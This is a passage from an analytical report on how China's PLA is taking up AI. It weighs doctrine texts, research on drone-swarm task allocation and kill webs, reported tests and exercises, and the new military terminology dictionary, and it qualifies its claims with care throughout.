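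The postscript is the best evidence for Mayer, because it gives the shift towards intelligentization as the first reason for revising the book. The spread of the term through the service chapters also supports him, since future senior commanders learn from those chapters what kind of force to build.

The rest of the text fits his reading poorly. Chapter 10 treats intelligentization as a feature of informatized wars. The new basic operational form adds domains to joint operations, but its name does not mention intelligentization, although a new dominant paradigm ought to appear there. The 2017 edition already referred to intelligentization, so the 2020 edition expanded an existing theme. Wuthnow concludes that the book is "not a fundamental rethinking" of China's military strategy.

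Mayer also attributes claims to the book that his article does not trace to it. He writes that the book presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions without giving subordinates more freedom, but he cites another scholar's article for this rather than the textbook. He also says the PLA sees artificial general intelligence as an extension of intelligentization and not as an ethical dilemma, based on a Chinese article from 2024. Both claims may be true of the PLA, but a reader can't use them to show what NDU taught in 2020. Mayer is more careful about results. He calls the book a "doctrinal bet" and expects no decisive edge for China in the short term, because it lacks access to advanced chips and the technical problems of autonomy remain unsolved.

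Clay and Lee's description fits the text better, but half of it, the point that the book contains no war plan, is weak evidence of how its writers viewed AI. A strategy textbook for a whole class of officers would not contain a war plan in any case.

The charge of abstraction is more useful. The book's first part discusses even the strategic guidelines without specific reference to the PLA, but other parts of the same revision are more specific. The book names the social media platforms for political work. It states that the coast guard should protect China's rights in the far seas as well as enforce the law in the near seas. A new section on joint operations to control important sea areas and passages names no locations, but it identifies the difficulty of supporting forces far from home. The passages on intelligentization don't specify any task that a commander should give to a machine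 or any decision that a human should keep, although Yuan Yun's group at AMS had published views on those questions a year earlier.

This vagueness may mean that NDU had specific ideas it could not publish, or that the PLA had not settled the questions. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found disagreements among PLA authors of the same years, which makes the second explanation more likely.

### The joint operations outline of November 2020

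Three months after NDU released the textbook, the CMC issued an outline for joint operations, initially for trial use. Unlike the textbook, the outline is doctrine, even in trial form, because the CMC formally issued it. The outline also appears to have filled the gap left by the previous generation of doctrine, which the PLA never formally issued.

The textbook may be a useful guide to the outline, because both deal with joint operations and they appeared close together. Its writers at NDU may have known about the outline in advance, and the new guidelines may well have shaped both documents. If so, multi-domain integrated joint operations could be an official idea that appeared in the textbook shortly before the PLA wrote it into binding rules.

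The CMC has not published the outline, so outsiders cannot check whether it uses the textbook's new term, defines it any better, or gives AI any role in command. The dates could be close simply because two institutions separately updated their texts after the same military reforms.

Officers would also need something between the two, because a book on national strategy does not explain how to run a campaign. NDU's textbook for that level, *Science of Campaigns* (战役学), dates from 2006, long before the PLA took up intelligentization. Wuthnow suggested in 2021 that the outline might prompt NDU to revise the textbook. A new edition would test the theory harder than SMS 2020 did, because it would have to explain what a commander should do differently when some forces are autonomous.

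## Technical research on swarms and kill webs, and what has reached the force

A commander of autonomous forces needs to know what they can do between orders, which is mainly an engineering question. Researchers at NUDT, AMS and other PLA institutes study two parts of it: how a swarm can divide up its tasks, and how to connect sensors to weapons so that losing one link does not stop an attack.

### How a swarm divides its tasks

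Two drones might have to attack a radar and a missile launcher, one target each. Drone A is 2 kilometres from the radar and 3 from the launcher. Drone B is 3 kilometres from the radar and 10 from the launcher. If A attacks the radar because it is nearer, B has to fly 10 kilometres to the launcher, and they fly 12 kilometres in total. If A attacks the launcher and B attacks the radar, they fly 6.

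A computer can find the best answer to this simple version even for hundreds of drones. The problem is much harder when each drone has several tasks, when one drone must jam the radar before another strikes the launcher, or when the targets move. Engineers then usually accept a good answer that the computer can find in time.

They also have to decide where the calculation happens. A central computer can work on the whole problem at once, but the swarm stops receiving instructions if jamming cuts the connection. Alternatively, the drones can bid for tasks, for instance by reporting how far each would have to fly. Neighbours compare bids, the best bidder keeps the task, and the rounds continue until the assignments stop changing. Simple bidding can still produce the 12-kilometre answer, because A makes the best bid for the radar. If jamming splits the swarm in two, both halves may also attack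 the same target and leave another alone.

The drones must also keep formation without colliding. Some of the papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed for RAND use "event-triggered" control for this. To save bandwidth, a drone typically sends an update only when its movement differs enough from its neighbours' estimate of it.

### Kill chains and kill webs

A kill chain is one sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, defines it as connecting particular nodes, such as sensors, networks and weapons, to achieve an effect on a target. A kill web contains several such sequences, so an attacker who loses one can use another.

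A hypothetical example shows the appeal of having more than one kill chain. Suppose a chain has three links (a sensor, a command post and a launcher) and each works 90 percent of the time. The chain needs all three, so it succeeds about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and fails about 27 percent. With two independent chains, the attack fails only if both fail, about 7 percent of the time (0.27 × 0.27).

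| Arrangement (illustration only) | Chance that the attack works |
|---|---|
| One chain | 73% |
| Two chains that share a command post | 87% |
| Two independent chains | 93% |
| Two options at each step, in any combination | 97% |

The last row is the closest to a true web because the sensor from one chain can feed the launcher from the other. The attack fails only when both options for the same step fail.

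The calculation assumes that links fail independently and at random. In war, one jammer or one faulty software update could disable both chains, and the enemy chooses what to hit. If jamming cut the reliability of every link to 50 percent, two chains would succeed only 23 percent of the time. The calculation also leaves out delay and deception, including cases where all the links work but send a missile at a decoy.

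Researchers can study some of these problems by modelling the web as a network. Sensors, command posts and weapons are the nodes, data links are the lines between them, and every route from a sensor through a command post to a weapon is a possible kill chain. They then delete nodes and see which routes survive. Three sensors, two command posts and three launchers, all connected, give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 routes. Destroying one sensor leaves 12, and destroying one command post leaves 9. Destroying both command posts leaves none, although six of the eight nodes are undamaged. This applies the reasoning of systems destruction warfare to one's own forces, and it implies that a designer should add command posts before launchers.

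Newspaper theorists now use the engineers' vocabulary. In *关注无人精确毁伤作战* ("Focusing on Unmanned Precision Destruction Operations"), a *PLA Daily* essay of 29 October, Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng (2026) call for replacing linear kill chains with an "intelligent kill web" of cheap, expendable unmanned systems. If the enemy destroyed some units or cut a link, other units would fill the gap by themselves. Wang and Yan give no reliability figures and present the idea as something the PLA urgently needs to explore. They also call for common data-link standards to remove barriers between unmanned forces in different domains, which suggests that those barriers still exist.

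### What fills the journals

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals, most of them technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Journal of National University of Defense Technology*. They sorted the research on kill chains into four areas.

| Research area | Examples of the problems |
|---|---|
| AI within the steps of a kill chain | Recognising radar jamming; telling an attack drone from a scout or a decoy |
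| Combining information across domains | Merging data from land, sea, air and space; planning missions that use all of them |
| Multiagent collaboration | Planning a swarm's routes, holding formation, dividing tasks |
| Data transmission and processing | Increasing bandwidth, reducing delay, detecting interference |

The fourth area, communication, limits the other three, because a web with many routes is useless if messages arrive late. Wang and colleagues take the number of papers on bandwidth and delay as a sign that communication is still a significant challenge.

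Gao Kai and Chen Liang, officers in an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, proposed in a newspaper in January 2025 that commanders stop choosing weapons in advance. Commanders would instead post a list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons and assign the strikes, much as a ride-hailing service assigns drivers. This describes a kill web without using the term. It shows that the idea has spread beyond the laboratories to an operational unit, though only as a proposal.

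In 2024, Pei, Shi and Huo of the National University of Defense Technology wrote that they expected unmanned systems to equal manned ones in number. As autonomy improves, they expected groups of unmanned systems to then become the "main actors" in war.

The missions in the journals include area defence, air combat and strikes on several targets. Wang and colleagues infer from this range that the PLA expects battles between swarms to become a standard part of war. This reads too much into the journals, since an engineer may pick air combat simply because it is difficult or because other papers use it.

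Their caveats support a more cautious reading. They say that academic journals may not represent what the PLA does, that they often had only an abstract, and that they could not judge which articles mattered most. They found reports of units in several regions using AI to manage supplies, but "only conceptual discussions" of faster decision cycles and multiagent collaboration in PLA publications, and no evidence of concrete use of either.

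In a July 2026 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, published by CNA, Welch examines how far China has progressed in conceptualizing, developing and deploying "kill processes." Most of the Chinese writing is still at the conceptual stage. Two separate reviews therefore reach the same main conclusion, but both rely on open publications and could miss the same secret work.

Welch also traces funding behind the research, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge their own method does not do. Funding shows that an institution considered a problem worth paying to study, which a published article alone does not show. But funding a task-allocation algorithm is a much earlier step than ordering drones.

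The Chinese literature also draws heavily on American concepts. By the late 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was promoting Mosaic Warfare, its name for webs of small, interchangeable sensors and weapons. A Chinese article about kill webs may therefore be explaining an American programme, proposing a copy of it or looking for ways to defeat it. A reader who counts such articles without separating these purposes will overestimate how much the PLA has planned for itself.

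### Do PLA authors worry about escalation?

Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. In *PLA Daily*'s theory articles from 2023, Takagi found authors who worried about both. The two findings are partly compatible, since little attention still leaves room for some concern, and Takagi attributed these worries to only some authors.

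Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the samples. There is no reason for a paper on keeping drones in formation to discuss how a war might start. Any warning would probably come near the end, where someone reading only the abstract would miss it. Takagi read a year of essays about war in general, where such warnings fit much better.

The type of publication cannot explain everything, because Wang and colleagues also collected articles from *PLA Daily*. But they found those articles by keyword search, and their paper focuses on kill chains and logistics.

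The years do not overlap, so PLA authors could also have lost interest in these risks after 2023, or editors could have started discouraging the subject. The later essays make a lasting change less likely, since in November 2026 *PLA Daily* printed the proposal by Sheng Fei's group for handovers to a human.

The RAND review also contains a counterexample. The NUDT authors who predict unmanned "main actors" warn in the same article that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and lower the threshold for military intervention. Their example is a "hegemonic country", a common Chinese term for the United States. Some PLA authors may thus see escalation mainly as a danger of American AI, and a search for doubts about China's own systems would miss their warnings.

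Wang and colleagues suggest that the silence may have one of three causes. PLA researchers may not appreciate the risks, may discuss them only in restricted journals, or may leave them to civilian experts. Takagi's evidence counts against a blanket rule of secrecy, since the army's newspaper had published such worries a year earlier, but it does not rule out secrecy about particular weapons. A review of all the theory articles from 2024 and 2025, like Takagi's review of those from 2023, would show whether the subject faded.

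### Tests, exercises and purchases

On 20 January 2026 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed an NUDT test of a drone swarm. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reported that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones in the test. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch 14*, add that the system launches many drones in a short time. Its algorithms then allocate tasks, and the drones can switch between reconnaissance, diversion and strike.

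The claim that the drones divide tasks among themselves and change roles is more significant than the number 200, since it corresponds to the research on task allocation. Companies that stage light shows fly far more drones from one computer, because each drone follows a path fixed beforehand. Outsiders can't measure from the broadcast how well the 200 drones would divide tasks and change roles against jamming, or with a third of them shot down.

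The test shows progress from discussion to hardware. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a study by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, reports that the PLA had been discussing since at least 2020 how one command node could coordinate dozens of drones. The test belongs to the second of Welch's stages, development, because a university ran it and, as far as the reports indicate, no operational unit took part.

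Industry has made similar claims. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation says one person can control its swarm of 96 drones. Its engineers say the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". CCTV showed what appears to be the same system, called Atlas, carrying out a complete operation against a strike zone containing three similar-looking targets, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. The company has a commercial interest in presenting the system favorably.

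Exercises are better evidence of adoption, because real units have to make the equipment work. Morris and colleagues report that on 4 January CCTV showed a navy unit using shipborne missiles to defend against several waves of attack drones. They conclude that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training requirements and no longer limited to one-off exercises. This is the strongest public evidence of routine use, but it concerns drones in general and doesn't show that units have autonomous swarms, since they can train against remotely piloted drones.

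An exercise by a combined-arms army brigade in August shows how easily a group of drones can be confused with a swarm. The headline of a *Science and Technology Daily* report by Liu Rongrong and Zhang Qiang (2026), *指导员研出新战法，无人机蜂群+装甲车，地空协同砺精兵*, describes a "drone swarm" working with armoured vehicles. In the exercise, several drones carrying breaching charges dived on an obstacle, and others laid smoke to blind the defenders before soldiers advanced. This was a sensible way to combine drones and infantry, but the report does not mention the drones coordinating with one another, and a human pilot could have flown each of them.

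The kill chain may be changing faster than the swarm. An August article from People's Daily Online (2026), *敵に勝利するための鍵を握る変数！* ("The Variable That Holds the Key to Defeating the Enemy"), describes unmanned systems as a new way for the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, to obtain information about targets. Morris and colleagues report that the H-6J bomber has appeared with reconnaissance pods on its wings, and that the fast, high-flying WZ-8 drone could supply the final targeting data for anti-ship missiles. Each of these systems gives missile units another way to find targets, so the chain starts to become a web without requiring AI to make the decision to fire.

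Other evidence is weaker. PLA procurement requests have covered AI prototypes that pilot unmanned combat vehicles, track ships and identify targets, but the requests don't show that the prototypes were delivered. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) repeats an anonymously sourced report in *The Economist* that PLA soldiers trained in unmanned warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd. In *PLA to mark 99th anniversary with equipment leap, combat readiness*, Liang (2026) describes scenes from a promotional documentary in which robotic "wolves" storm a beach with rocket launchers.

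The PLA has also reorganised itself around networks. In April 2024 it created an Information Support Force, which Xi called a key pillar for building and operating the network information system. Wang and colleagues note that NUDT's College of Information and Communication became a university under that force in June 2025. A kill web needs technicians who can keep its links working, so a lasting change in who trains them may matter more than another drone demonstration.

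Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judges that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, because they lack systematic and reliable information. The public record still supports a rough ranking. Drones are used in regular training, and swarms that divide their own tasks are being tested. AI-enabled battlefield command, which Nouwens considers a distant prospect, is still mostly conceptual.

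### The new military terminology

In late November 2026, *PLA Daily* announced that the PLA had issued the whole force a new edition of its official dictionary, *Military Terminology* (军语), replacing the 2011 edition. The compilers updated more than 80 percent of the content, according to Kang Zizhan and Jia Qilong (2026) in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* ("New Words and Meanings in the New *Military Terminology* Reflect a Clear Focus on Preparing for War"). One new entry is "unmanned swarm saturation attack" (无人集群饱和攻击).

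Unlike a journal article, the dictionary is official, but it governs only terminology. The entry shows that the compilers considered the term important enough to standardize across the services. It is not an order to carry out such an attack or evidence that any unit can.

It is also unclear from the name how much autonomy the attack involves. A saturation attack sends more weapons than the defence can stop at once, and a large group of remotely piloted drones could do that. The word 集群 (swarm) can also mean just a cluster or group. Readers would need the definition to tell whether the drones have to coordinate among themselves.

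An AMS expert who helped compile the dictionary told the newspaper that it meets the basic needs of joint operations under future "informatized conditions". That wording fits the strategic guidelines of 2014 and 2019, though it may be just a stock phrase. But AMS researchers have written about intelligentized warfare for years, so the expert must have known the newer term and still used the older one.

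The announcement does not use the word "intelligentized." This is modest evidence that the dictionary does not give the concept a prominent place, since reporters looking for signs of modernity would have had good reason to mention it. However, they named only a few of the new entries, and the dictionary could still define intelligentized warfare. If it does, the important detail will be whether the definition treats it as a separate form of war or as an advanced phase of informatized war. Li Shijiang's group and the infantry college authors disagreed on this question.
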